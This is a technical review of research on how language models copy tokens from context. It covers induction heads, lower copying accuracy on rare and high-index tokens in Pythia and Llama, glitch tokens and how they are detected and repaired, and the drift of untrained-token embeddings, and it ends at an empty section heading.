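In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters had 13 to 15 induction heads when they copied random sequences. A variant with a separate component for copying had 4, one of which usually did most of the copying. In an ordinary model, other heads could therefore make up the difference when one copies a token weakly. If 14 equally strong heads varied independently, the relative spread of their sum would be about a quarter of a single head's. Nobody has shown that they do, and the scores in this study are averaged over tokens. Comparing the two kinds of model token by token would be a good test of whether having many heads makes copying more even.

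Saanum (2025) found that the induction heads of Qwen2.5-1.5B differ in what they attend to when A has occurred several times with different successors. Some attend more to the first successor and some to the last, while for others it depends on the tokens that came before A. These differences in matching strategy reveal little about which tokens a head copies well, but a test with a single earlier A, like the one from March 2023, would miss some of them.

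Feucht and colleagues compared words of different token lengths in a translation task, using 256 prompts per task. Heads that seem to carry the meaning of whole words mattered less for single-token French words than for words of two or three tokens. The researchers suggest that heads that normally copy literal tokens may be able to carry a word's meaning when the word fits into one token. If so, how a model copies a word may depend partly on how the tokeniser splits it.

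## Frequent and rare tokens in the Pythia models

Rarity is an obvious possible explanation when a model copies a token badly. A common word may occur billions of times in the training text and a rare token only a few thousand times, so the rare token's vectors get much less training. The March 2023 experiment left open whether rarity affects copying. *Illusion or Algorithm?* examined the question in 2025 with much larger models from the Pythia family, which comes in ten sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers published the training text and copies of each model saved during training, so researchers can track how copying develops.

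### The copying task

In the test, a model reads a pattern of ten random tokens, a target token, ten more random tokens, and then the pattern again, after which it should predict the target. The last token of the pattern is A and the target is B. The researchers ran 1,000 sequences per condition and counted a success when the model ranked the target as the most probable next token.

In the standard version, the tokens were common whole words from the Brown corpus, a collection of American English texts from 1961. Every Pythia model with at least 410 million parameters scored between 98.6% and 99.9%, and four Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters all scored 100.0%. The researchers agree with Olsson and colleagues that models copy patterns they have not encountered before.

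These near-perfect scores depend heavily on the length of the pattern. The table gives the percentage accuracy on common words with a gap of ten tokens.

| Model | 1-token pattern | 2 tokens | 5 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2.1 | 3.7 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Pythia-160M | 7.8 | 21.8 | 48.5 | 51.8 |
| Pythia-410M | 69.4 | 91.3 | 97.5 | 99.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 53.6 | 88.4 | 98.0 | 99.7 |
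| Pythia-12B | 82.2 | 97.6 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 39.6 | 96.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

With a one-token pattern, the sequence is A, B, ten other tokens and A again, which is the case that Olsson and colleagues' rule describes. The largest Pythia model misses the target 18% of the time on these sequences and the 2.8-billion-parameter model 46% of the time, although all the tokens are common words. Longer patterns probably help because heads that match on two or more tokens have more tokens to match, and because a longer repeated stretch is stronger evidence that the text is repeating itself. A ten-token pattern therefore tests copying under favourable conditions. Scores are so close to the maximum that the model might still correctly predict a token that it copies somewhat weakly.

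The last two rows also show that accuracy is only loosely related to the heads. The instruction-tuned Llama is the same network after extra training to follow instructions, but it does less than half as well on one-token patterns. The extra training may have altered its heads. But the model still copies perfectly after ten-token patterns, so it seems more likely that the training only reduced its tendency to continue short, meaningless strings by repetition.

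### Accuracy by token index

To compare common and rare tokens, the researchers used each token's index (its number in the vocabulary) as a stand-in for its frequency. They considered it impractical to count tokens in training sets of this size, and Llama's makers have not published their training set.

Byte-pair encoding builds vocabularies like Pythia's from single characters or bytes. It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, makes that pair a new token with the next free number, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. Common strings therefore tend to get low numbers. The researchers divided Pythia's vocabulary into 51 ranges of 1,000 numbers and drew all the tokens in each sequence from a single range.

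Accuracy fell as the index rose. The correlation was −0.70 in the models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters and −0.76 in the one with 12 billion, and it was statistically significant at every size. The models were also less accurate on each of the 51 ranges than on the common words. The researchers report the same pattern for Llama.

A correlation of −0.70 means that a straight line through the 51 averages accounts for about half of the variation between them. It doesn't show how steep the line is. The line must have some slope, because each average comes from 1,000 sequences and has some random error, which would hide a very small trend. For a correlation this strong, accuracy would have to fall between the first range and the last by at least about one percentage point if it averaged 99%, or about three points if it averaged 90%. But a far steeper fall could produce the same correlation,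 so the weakness could be barely noticeable or severe.

### The gap over the course of training

Pythia's training ran for 143,000 steps of about 2 million tokens each. Up to step 512, the largest model copies almost nothing. At two of the early checkpoints it scores between 0.1% and 0.8% on the lowest ranges and zero on the rest. The researchers take this as a sign that copying begins with common tokens, but the scores are too small to show that. A score of 0.1% is one success in 1,000 sequences, and each range contains 1,000 tokens, so a model that always answered with the same common word would do about as well.

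The evidence from step 1,000 is much better because by then the model copies a fair number of sequences. Most of these are made of low-numbered tokens, and the correlation with the index has a magnitude of about 0.95. Over the next few thousand steps, accuracy on the higher ranges largely catches up. The correlation weakens to about 0.7 by step 20,000 and stays there for the rest of training. The gap in accuracy between the first and last ranges also peaks around step 1,000, then shrinks and levels off above zero. The gap is about the same size in all the models with at least 410 million parameters.

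The researchers suspect that induction heads form between steps 512 and 1,000. This fits a formula from Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They found that the step at which the heads begin to form depends on the number of sequences per step, S, and the length of each sequence, L, but not on the size of the model:

step = e^13.26 / (S^0.37 × L^0.62)

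Pythia trained on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens at a time, so its heads should begin to form at about step 390. Accuracy should improve a little later, because the correct token may rise a long way in the ranking before it reaches the top. (The formula isn't an independent prediction, since Aoyama and colleagues also checked it against Pythia models.)

Accuracy could hide gradual progress, so the researchers also measured the log probability of the target. They found the same ordering, with low-numbered tokens ahead. Some of this gap is unrelated to copying, because the log probabilities of rare tokens start lower. A model gives rare tokens a lower probability than common ones even before it can copy.

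*Illusion or Algorithm?* infers from the levelling-off that neither more training nor larger models would close the gap. The constant correlation is poor evidence for this, because a correlation can stay at 0.7 while the differences behind it shrink to almost nothing. The gap itself is better evidence, but both measures of it have problems. One subtracts the accuracy of the worst range from that of the best, so with 51 ranges of 1,000 sequences each, chance alone would produce a gap of about 1.4 percentage points at 99% accuracy. The other subtracts the accuracy of the last range from that of the first. Chance does not inflate that figure, but Pythia's vocabulary ends shortly after number 50,000, so the last range can contain only a few hundred tokens, and a handful of odd ones could lower its accuracy.

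If the gap levels off, rarity alone is a less convincing explanation for it. By the end of training, a typical token has occurred about seven times as often as it had by step 20,000. If the model had merely seen the rare tokens too few times, the gap should have kept narrowing, although later examples have less effect because the learning rate falls towards the end. A few tokens that are almost absent from the training text would explain a plateau more easily. Suppose the model never learns to copy 30 of the 1,000 tokens in a range but copies the rest as well as common words. Accuracy on that range would then stay three percentage points below accuracy on common words, however long training continued.

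### What else changes with the index

The researchers acknowledge that a token's index does not correspond directly to its frequency, partly because developers often build a tokeniser on different text from the model's training data. This matters less for Pythia, whose tokeniser and training data come from the same collection of text.

Byte-pair encoding also puts some rare tokens into low ranges. For example, a tokeniser might create "Austral" as a step towards "Australia" and "Australian". Once the longer tokens exist, "Austral" hardly ever occurs alone, but it keeps its number. The lowest range also includes the single characters and bytes from which the merging starts, and some of those are rare outside longer tokens. These misplaced tokens would make the measured correlation weaker than the true one.

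Tokens with high indices differ from those with low indices in more than frequency. They are likely to include more word fragments, pieces of code and other languages, and undertrained tokens. If the models copy fragments less accurately than whole words, or always fail on a few undertrained tokens, accuracy will fall as the index rises even if they copy ordinary rare words perfectly well.

Frequency doesn't seem to fully explain the results. The models did better on the Brown corpus words than on every range, including the first, which should contain the most common tokens in the vocabulary. If only frequency mattered, they should have done about as well on the first range, or better. Whole words may be easier to copy than fragments and single characters, or the rare tokens in the first range may have pulled its average down.

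Counting tokens in Pythia's training text would remove much of this uncertainty. The text is public, and a small sample would be enough. A 1% sample would contain about 3 billion tokens, so a token that makes up one ten-millionth of the text would appear about 300 times, enough to estimate its frequency to within about 6%. A researcher could then leave out the undertrained tokens and compare common and rare tokens of the same kind, such as English words of similar length that each fit into one token. If accuracy were still lower on the rare tokens, rarity itself would be the cause.

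### Where copying fails

The experiment measured only the models' answers. All the tokens in a sequence come from the same range, so when A is rare, B is too. The failure could therefore be in recognising A, in copying B or in the final scoring.

Converting logits to probabilities could by itself produce a large gap between frequent and rare tokens. If the heads raise every repeated token's logit by 12, a token that starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 ends up at 94%, while one that starts at 1 in 100 million ends up at 0.2%. The real difference is probably smaller, because a context full of rare tokens should make rare tokens more likely.

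The smallest Pythia models can copy poorly even when a head attends strongly to the correct position. Saldaña Ulloa found a head in Pythia-160M that gives the correct position about 98% of its attention on repeated random tokens, but the model copied only 51.8% of the ten-token patterns. Pythia-70M also has a high-scoring head, but its accuracy was between 2.4% and 7.3% on patterns of five tokens or more. With patterns and gaps of ten tokens, it was 4.8%, about what the model would get by picking one of the 21 different tokens in the context at random. In both models, much of the failure must happen after the head finds the match, either because the head adds too little to the target's logit or because other parts of the model outweigh it. The larger models could be failing to copy rare tokens for the same reason, even when their heads attend to the correct position.

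*Illusion or Algorithm?* includes some analysis of Pythia-12B's internals. The researchers split the unembedding matrix into 5,120 directions and measured how much each one contributed to the logit of the correct answer. The strongest contribution peaked around step 1,000, when the gap between token ranges was widest, and the number of directions with a sizeable contribution peaked around step 20,000, when the correlation levelled off. The researchers suspect a connection, but the only evidence so far is that these changes happened at about the same points in training. They also analysed only the standard form of the tasks and did not test common and rare tokens separately.

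A better experiment would draw the pattern and the target from different frequency ranges. A rare target after a pattern of common words would test the output of B, and a common target after a pattern of rare tokens would test the recognition of A. Measuring the rise in log-odds against a shuffled context, as the March 2023 experiment did, would largely remove the advantage that common tokens start with. Recording how much attention the induction heads give to the target's position would help distinguish a failed match from a failed copy.

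### Whether the result refutes the claim

The researchers write that their finding "directly refutes" the statement that models copy patterns regardless of what A and B are. They are very probably right if the statement means that the whole model copies every token equally well. The template keeps the distance and the number of competing tokens constant, and accuracy still falls as the token index rises in two families of models. The doubts about the index concern why this happens and how much of the vocabulary is affected. Whether the weak tokens are rare, fragmentary or undertrained, the models copy them less accurately than common words.

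The result is much weaker evidence about whether one operation serves all tokens. The simple circuit already allows frequency to matter, contrary to the researchers' argument that the induction-head hypothesis cannot explain why it should. The circuit applies the same weights to every token's vectors, and the vectors of rare tokens have had less training.

*Illusion or Algorithm?* also describes copying as dependent on "token co-occurrence statistics", but the experiment did not test this. The researchers varied how common individual tokens were, not how often tokens occur together. Only a dependence on co-occurrence would point to stored associations between particular tokens.

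These results don't count against the open-ended reading, since rare tokens did occur in training. The researchers' overall position is more moderate than the word "refutes" suggests. They conclude that learning from context generalises to new patterns but remains sensitive to token statistics, and that it is neither mere memorisation nor a full symbolic algorithm.

### How a model learns to copy

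If models do copy rare tokens less accurately, the reason may be how often copying them helps predict the training text. Aoyama and colleagues studied which kinds of repetition lead a model to form induction heads. They trained 60 two-layer models on artificial text with realistic word-pair statistics, and varied the recurrence and reliability of the repetitions. Recurrence is the share of positions at which a token from earlier in the context appears again. Reliability is the share of those cases in which the same token follows it as before.

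Reliability mattered more. With a recurrence of 10% and a reliability of 90%, induction heads formed. With the two figures swapped they did not, although in both cases 9% of all tokens completed a repeated pair. In the equation that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to the results, reliability has more than two and a half times the weight of recurrence. For the best head to reach a prefix-matching score of 0.5, the text needs

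reliability = 0.156 × recurrence^(−0.378)

This works out at 37% when recurrence is 10%, and 89% when recurrence is only 1%.

These are averages over a whole text, and they concern whether heads form at all, so applying them to single tokens is speculative. If they do apply, a token's rarity could both help and hinder learning to copy. The word "the" recurs constantly but usually with a different word after it, so copying its last successor usually gives the wrong prediction. A rare surname is absent from most pages, but a page that mentions it once often mentions it again, and its tokens appear in the same order each time. Each occurrence of a rare token may therefore be a better training example for copying than an occurrence of "the", but there are far fewer of them. It isn't obvious which effect is larger, so a study with real token counts should also measure how often each token is followed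 by the same token as before.

Uneven token frequencies may help induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues also trained models on nine kinds of fully synthetic text. When recurrence was 10% and reliability 30%, close to the minimum, only models trained on one kind formed the heads. In that text, a few tokens were very common and most were rare, as in natural language. Each token also affected which one came next, and tokens in the same group behaved alike.

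Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, tested the role of practice more directly by removing the training signal for copying. They trained two models with 1 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens, using Pythia's settings. One was trained normally. For the other, called HAPAX, training ignored errors on any token that had appeared earlier in the context right after the same preceding token. These tokens made up 31.7% of the total and stayed in the context as input for later predictions.

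HAPAX's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's on random sequences of 25 tokens shown twice. HAPAX's ten best heads had an average prefix-matching score of 0.40, compared with 0.61 in the ordinary model, and six of those ten lowered the probability of the correct token. So a model that isn't rewarded in training for repeating pairs becomes much worse at copying, which would fit the theory that models copy rare tokens badly because those tokens appear in few repeated pairs.

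But HAPAX is an imperfect model of what happens to a rare token. Its training counted errors only where the current token and the next formed a new pair, so copying a token that had followed the current one earlier would always have been wrong. Training therefore discouraged copying as well as not rewarding it. This may be why several of HAPAX's heads find the right token and then suppress it, and why HAPAX got worse at repeating natural text as training went on. A rare token gives the model little practice at copying, which is a milder handicap than being trained not to copy.

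HAPAX kept a third of its copying ability, which Şahin and colleagues thought it might have learned from near-repetitions. For example, the embeddings of "National" with and without a space in front have a cosine similarity of 0.84 in the ordinary model, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction. In a stricter version, training also ignored pairs whose tokens resembled those of an earlier pair, and accuracy on random repetition fell by 89% instead of 66%. This version excluded 52.5% of all tokens, so part of the extra drop may be due to less training. That probably isn't the full explanation, because the stricter model was still as good as the ordinary one at naming the capitals of countries.

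If models learn to copy a token partly through training on similar ones, a rare token should copy well when it resembles common ones. For example, a rare plural of a common noun would be easier to copy than a string from a computer log that resembles no common token, even if both occurred equally often. Similarity to common tokens would then be worth measuring alongside frequency.

Şahin and colleagues also found a hint that matching needs less training than copying. They took the output of a layer containing previous-token heads from a partly trained model and inserted it into an untrained one. The highest prefix-matching score in the untrained model rose from 0.076 to 0.122, although its heads had not been trained. This small rise suggests that some heads begin to attend to the right position as soon as information about the previous token is available. Heads might therefore have more difficulty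 copying rare tokens than matching them.

A selective version of HAPAX could test whether practice on some tokens carries over to others. A researcher could choose two groups of equally common tokens and ignore the model's errors on repeated pairs only when the token to be copied belongs to one of the groups. Training would also have to ignore errors wherever copying would predict a token from that group but a different token follows, because otherwise the model would learn not to copy the group. If the model then copied both groups equally well, it would have learned an operation that extends to tokens it never practised copying. If it copied the excluded group worse, it would be learning to copy at least partly token by token, which alone would put rare tokens at a disadvantage.

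## Glitch tokens: asking models to repeat strings they hardly saw

Some tokens are so scarce in the training text that a model may be unable to repeat them when asked. Rumbelow and Watkins came across this failure in January 2023 while clustering the token embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J (an open model with 6 billion parameters). The same odd strings kept appearing near the centres of unrelated clusters, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp", which begins with a space. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) reported that these strings caused a previously undocumented kind of failure in GPT models. When they asked a GPT-3 model to repeat "GoldMagikarp", for example, it answered "You said 'slaught'." Such strings are now known as glitch tokens.

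In a follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), Rumbelow and Watkins measured the failure in three models with public weights. Each prompt contained three quoted strings, each followed by a copy of itself, and then a fourth string for the model to repeat.

| Model | 85 glitch tokens | 100 English words | 100 nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-2 XL | 51% | 98% | 94% |
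| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The models repeated nonsense strings of letters and digits about as well as English words, so a model can copy a string that has no meaning. But a tokeniser normally splits a nonsense string into several short tokens that were common in the model's training data, whereas a glitch token is a single token that was rare in it.

No sharp line separates glitch tokens from other tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins collected 374 anomalous tokens and considered 133 of them "truly weird" and the other 241 "merely confused".

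### Why vocabularies contain such tokens

Byte-pair encoding creates a token for any string that is common enough in the text used to build the vocabulary. If the developers then train the model on different text, or filter out the pages where the string was common, the token stays in the vocabulary but the model has almost no examples to learn it from. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traces several glitch tokens, including " Adinida", to the usernames of prolific members of a Reddit forum where people count upwards together, one number per post.

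A single document can be enough to create glitch tokens. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traces several long tokens in StarCoder2, a family of code models, to one file that repeats a string of mock Latin to illustrate long variable names. Other glitch tokens are left over from merging, such as GPT-2's " TheNitrome", an intermediate step in building " TheNitromeFan".

Token frequencies support this explanation. *Glitch Token Catalog* lists how many files in OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training text, contain each token. Most known glitch tokens are rare there, and most of the rarest tokens it tested behaved as glitch tokens.

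### Small vectors and average vectors

In some models, though not all, glitch tokens tend to have the smallest embeddings because training hardly touched them. If a model has separate input and output vectors, a token's embedding receives gradient updates only when the token appears in the input. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, so the embedding of a token that never appears drifts towards zero.

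But this depends on the training settings. Land and Bartolo found that the software used to train Pythia shrinks only the embeddings in use, which leaves those of undertrained tokens small but not close to zero. The first version of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had no weight decay on embeddings.

Rumbelow and Watkins had instead noticed that many glitch tokens in GPT-2 small and GPT-J were among the closest to the average of all the embeddings. In GPT-J, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 from the average, while the typical token is 1.00 away. A vector near the average isn't necessarily short, because the average can itself be long. In GPT-2 XL the pattern was reversed, with glitch tokens among the farthest from the average and common words such as " It" and " That" among the closest.

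GPT-2 XL also repeated more than twice as many glitch tokens as the other two models. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that closeness to the average might make a token harder to repeat, but three models are too few to show this, and the models differ in other ways.

Glitch tokens that are close to the average embedding are also close to one another. In GPT-J, "EStreamFrame" is also 0.063 from the average, so it is at most about 0.13 from " SolidGoldMagikarp". Attention heads may not distinguish such tokens well, although the rescaling before each attention layer could magnify the small difference between them. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked GPT-3 for one glitch token, it sometimes answered with another, but its embeddings are not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the two were close together.

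### Finding undertrained tokens from the weights

Rumbelow and Watkins found their glitch tokens partly by accident. Land and Bartolo later developed a systematic search that works on any model with public weights.

1. They set aside tokens that they could not test with an ordinary prompt. Some contain only part of a character. Others can never reach the model from ordinary text, because the tokeniser always encodes their text in some other way.

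2. They rank the remaining tokens by an indicator calculated from the weights. For models with separate input and output vectors, the indicator is the length of the input embedding, with the shortest ranked first. For models that use the same vector for both, it is the cosine distance from u, the average vector of some tokens known to be unused. For a token with vector E, this is 1 − (E · u) / (|E| |u|), with the smallest ranked first.

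3. They take the top 2% and insert each token into three prompts. The first describes a device that repeats its input exactly and gives 19 identical examples with the token in quotation marks. The second asks what the token means, after an example in which an assistant begins its answer by quoting the word in question. The third announces a phrase that repeats indefinitely and then prints the token several times in a row.

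4. The model generates three tokens after each prompt. If it never gives the target a probability of 1% or more, they count the token as undertrained.

To find out how many tokens the 2% cut-off misses, Land and Bartolo ran the prompts on all 49,575 eligible tokens of OLMo v1.7. Of the 191 tokens that failed, 175 were among the 993 top-ranked candidates. The indicator caught 92% of the failures, and only about one in 3,000 of the lower-ranked tokens failed. But most of the candidates passed, so a small embedding makes it more likely, but not certain, that the model will fail to repeat a token. The indicators also correlated with token frequency in OLMo's training data across the whole frequency range, not just among the rarest tokens.

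In most of the models they tested, the confirmed tokens made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. The number depends heavily on whether the vocabulary and the model come from similar text, as six models with about 50,000 tokens each show:

| Model | Origin of its vocabulary | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2's own | 67 |
| GPT-J | GPT-2 | 200 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | 103 |
| GPT-NeoX | the Pile, its own training text | 10 |
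| Pythia | the Pile, its own training text | 14 |
| OLMo v1.7 | GPT-NeoX | 178 |

OLMo and Pythia have nearly the same vocabulary, but OLMo trained on different text and has more than twelve times as many confirmed glitch tokens. Likewise, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed glitch token in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2.

The 14 Pythia tokens on the list are far too few to explain why the model's copying gets worse as the token index rises, because the decline extends over 51 ranges of 1,000 indices. But Land and Bartolo's test detects only severe failures. A token that the model outputs with a probability of 5% after 19 examples would pass, though the model would almost certainly fail to copy it after a single example. There could therefore be many more tokens that Pythia copies poorly.

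### Which step fails

The first of the three prompts helps narrow down where copying fails. The target (B, in the terms used earlier) always follows the same opening quotation mark (A), which is an ordinary token. An induction head that matches the final quotation mark to any earlier one in the examples will find the target right after it. If the model still gives the target a probability below 1%, failure to recognise A is unlikely to be the cause. More likely, B has a poor input vector, the heads fail to copy it, or other tokens get higher final scores.

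The final scoring step alone can block a model from outputting a token, even one that is familiar as input. Jamba, which combines transformer layers with another architecture, has a special token that marks the start of a text. The token's vectors indicate that it was present in the training data, but the model only received it as input and never had to predict it. In Land and Bartolo's test, the highest probability Jamba gave this token was about one in 100 million.

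### How failure rates depend on the test

Later studies found many more glitch tokens, mainly because they defined failure differently. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) counts a token only if it fails on all three prompts, since a single prompt can give inconsistent results. Land and Bartolo also required failure on three prompts, but their definition of failure was stricter. In *GlitchMiner*, a token fails if it isn't the model's top prediction. A token with a probability of 20% therefore fails if another token has 30%, but it passes Land and Bartolo's test.

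Wu and colleagues also search differently. They look for tokens that leave the model undecided about what to say next. Their search prompt asks the model to repeat the token and supplies the beginning of the answer, up to the opening quotation mark. They then calculate the entropy of the model's next prediction,

H = −(sum of p × log p over all tokens)

which is high when the probability is spread over many candidates. Starting from one token, the search estimates the entropy of its 32 nearest neighbours in embedding space, tests the eight most promising and moves on from the one with the highest entropy.

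With 2,000 candidates per model, this search found an average of 980 glitch tokens per model across ten models, compared with 886 for a ranking by embedding length. In Llama-2-7B, it found 532, compared with 186. At least 346 of the 532 must therefore have embeddings outside the 2,000 shortest, which is further evidence that glitch tokens don't all have the shortest embeddings. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the ranking by length found slightly more.

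*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested the entire vocabularies of ten models, including recent ones such as Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model had to repeat every token, spell it and count its characters, and a token counted as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. By this definition, glitch tokens make up 11.9% to 19.5% of each vocabulary. Unlike copying, spelling and counting require knowledge of the letters inside a token. On repetition alone, failure rates range from 6.8% for Qwen3.8-27B to 9.6% for Mistral-7B.

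Results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 models, which have vocabularies of the same size, show how much the definition matters.

| Study | A token fails if | Failures | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | its probability stays below 1% in three prompts | 556 | 0.4% |
| Wu and colleagues | it is never the top prediction in three prompts | at least 1,164 | at least 0.9% |
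| Tang and colleagues | the model's answer isn't an exact match | 11,733 | 9.1% |

The third study's failure rate is higher mainly because its test is much easier to fail. The first two studies tested only the most suspicious candidates, but that can't explain most of the difference, since hardly any severe failures in OLMo lay outside the top 2%. The third test requires an exact match, so a chat model fails if it drops a token's leading space, which Land and Bartolo noticed models often do even with normal tokens. Some of the 11,733 failures may therefore be formatting differences, and the 9.1% is better read as an upper estimate of the share of tokens the model cannot copy.

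Even on the strictest of these tests, models fail to repeat some tokens, and newer vocabularies have not removed the problem. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) describes how two DeepSeek models mistook the token " Nameeee" for an emoji or a mathematical expression. Glitch tokens therefore clearly show that models as a whole do not copy all tokens equally well, but they are much weaker evidence about the induction heads, because these tests record only the model's answers.

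### Re-spelling a token with ordinary ones

A model can receive the same text as different sequences of tokens. "Infrastructure", for example, is a single token in Qwen3.8-27B, but the model can also receive it as three shorter ones. Tang and colleagues repair glitch tokens without changing the model by replacing each one in the input with a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same text. They shortlist up to eight such sequences for each glitch token, choose one by testing them on a set of prompts, and evaluate the repair on different prompts.

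After re-spelling, 85% of the glitch tokens passed all three tasks, on average across the ten models. Re-spelling repaired 82% of the tokens that had originally failed repetition. So in most cases the model can copy the text but lacks a usable way to represent it as one token.

Re-spelling a glitch token as shorter tokens doesn't show whether its input vector or its output vector caused the failure, because the model can then repeat the shorter tokens without using either vector.

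Two other results suggest that the input vector is often part of the problem. Tang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted the 32 tokens after a glitch token. Re-spelling the glitch token left those 32 tokens unchanged but reduced the models' loss on them by 3.8% on average. The glitch token had evidently given the models poorer information about the text than the re-spelling did, which a bad output vector alone would not explain.

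The second result comes from GlitchEdit, a rival method that Tang and colleagues included for comparison. It blends a glitch token's embedding with those of nearby normal tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate input and output vectors, this repaired 59% of the glitch tokens without changing their output vectors. But the test compares text rather than token numbers, so the edit may have improved how the model processes the token as input, allowing it to spell the token out with several smaller ones even if the glitch token's own output vector is still useless.

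Re-spelling doesn't always work either. Undoing the last merge repaired only 38% to 44% of glitch tokens in three models, and splitting them into single characters or bytes repaired at most 54%, even with no limit on length. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues deleted the merge rules that produce glitch tokens, which also broke up many normal tokens. Between 6.5% and 9.7% of all normal tokens then began to fail at least one task. Models evidently handle some strings better in one spelling than in another, even when every piece is a normal token.

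### Instructed repetition and bare repetition

Most of these tests use instructed repetition, in which the prompt instructs the model to repeat a string. The model must interpret the instruction, identify which part of the prompt to repeat and begin its answer appropriately. It can fail at any of these steps even if its induction heads work perfectly. Bare repetition, in which the model continues a sequence of tokens that has started to recur, depends more directly on induction heads.

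Land and Bartolo's third prompt contains little more than the same token repeated. Every token they confirmed had a probability below 1% on all three prompts. But in a run of one token, A and B are identical, so attention to any earlier copy leads to the right answer. The third prompt therefore doesn't show how well the model would copy a glitch token in a varied sequence.

A student project compared the two kinds of repetition in GPT-2 small. For the instructed task, it used 12 versions of a request to repeat a string, adapted from Rumbelow and Watkins, and ended each prompt with "The string you said is:". Over 1,000 trials, the model repeated 34% of ordinary tokens and 16% of glitch tokens exactly. GPT-2 wasn't trained to follow instructions, so a low score even on ordinary tokens isn't surprising. For the bare task, the model read a random sequence of tokens several times and had to produce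 it once more. The reported accuracy was 91% for ordinary tokens and 90% for glitch tokens.

The student took this as weak evidence that glitch tokens harm performance on complex tasks more than on simple ones. Induction heads also seemed to copy glitch tokens almost as well as other tokens.

The student later returned to the code and found that the comparison was mistaken, because the bare test had used ordinary tokens instead of glitch tokens. Both figures, 91% and 90%, therefore describe ordinary tokens and are not evidence about glitch tokens. The student reran the experiments and reported that "the relative performance decrease is similar across anomalous and non-anomalous tokens", adding that there was no longer any strong reason to believe the main claim.

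The correction includes no new percentages, but it allows a rough estimate. Suppose that moving from bare to instructed repetition reduces accuracy by the same proportion for both kinds of token, and that the original instructed scores still hold. Ordinary tokens fall from 91% to 34%. If glitch tokens fall by the same proportion to 16%, their accuracy on bare repetition must be

91% × 16 / 34 = about 43%

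This calculation relies on a loosely worded sentence, and "similar" may cover a wide range. But if it is even roughly right, the corrected experiment suggests the opposite of the original. GPT-2 small would copy glitch tokens much less accurately than ordinary ones, even when it only had to continue a repeated sequence.

### Induction heads have yet to be tested on glitch tokens

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have measured prefix-matching or copying scores for induction heads on glitch tokens. The student project plotted the attention of a known induction head in GPT-2 small on a repeated sequence, but did not compare its attention to glitch tokens and to ordinary ones. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier detection method, GlitchProber, that uses the outputs of attention layers to tell glitch tokens from normal ones. This suggests that attention layers process the two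 differently, but it does not show which heads are responsible or whether they fail to match or to copy.

A direct test could use the earlier design for rare tokens, with a glitch token as either A or B and an ordinary token in the other role. GPT-J would be a good first model because its glitch tokens have very similar embeddings. If that similarity interferes with matching, its heads should match a glitch token in the A role less reliably when the context contains other glitch tokens than when all the other tokens are ordinary.

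## Untrained tokens and the limits of the output layer

Most glitch tokens are undertrained rather than untrained, so they can't show whether copying extends to tokens that never occurred in training. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test by keeping 100 tokens in the vocabulary but out of the training data. Their models solved logic puzzles in which arbitrary tokens name propositions. Given the rule "If A then B" and the fact A, a model should answer "yes" when asked whether B is true.

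The puzzles had up to 20 names and 40 rules, and the models (10 layers, 60 to 75 million parameters) wrote out the derivation before answering. Writing the derivation takes more than induction heads, but it does require copying names from the puzzle.

The standard transformer solved puzzles with familiar names but failed when even one name was an untrained token, because it had learned not to output such tokens. It often omitted the untrained name from its derivations or replaced it with a familiar one. Most of its mistakes were answering "no" when the correct answer was "yes".

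### Why the vectors of untrained tokens become alike

A token's vectors can change during training even if the token never occurs. At each position the model gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, and training then lowers the scores of all the wrong ones. An untrained token is always wrong. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, a step of plain gradient descent changes its unembedding u to

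new u = (1 − ηλ) × u − η × (average of p × h)

where h is the model's final vector at a position and p is the probability it gave the token there. The second term pushes the unembeddings of all untrained tokens away from the same final vectors. Lazić and colleagues prove that the distance between any two of them obeys

new distance ≤ (1 − ηλ + η r² q) × old distance

Here r is the maximum length of h, and q is the highest probability the model gives to either token. Layer normalisation limits r, and q approaches zero as the model learns the data. Once r²q is smaller than λ, the two vectors move closer together at every step.

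This proof covers plain gradient descent, but these models were trained with AdamW, a common optimiser for transformers. Their untrained tokens still became far more similar to one another than other tokens did, even without weight decay, where the formula predicts no shrinking. This is probably because AdamW divides each weight's updates by the size of its recent gradients, so even very small gradients can move a vector a long way if their direction stays the same.

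In these experiments Lazić and colleagues measured cosine similarity, which can rise without the vectors getting any closer. For example, two perpendicular vectors of length 1 have a similarity of 0. Adding the same vector of length 3, perpendicular to both, raises their similarity to 0.9 but doesn't change the distance between them. But once a layer rescales them to length 1, they are only about a third as far apart as the original pair.

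The models in this study use the same vector as embedding and unembedding, so the drift affects both matching and output. It makes two untrained names harder to distinguish when the heads match tokens, and makes it harder for the output layer to score one above the other. In a model with separate vectors, the drift would affect only the unembeddings.

### Restoring the ability to copy

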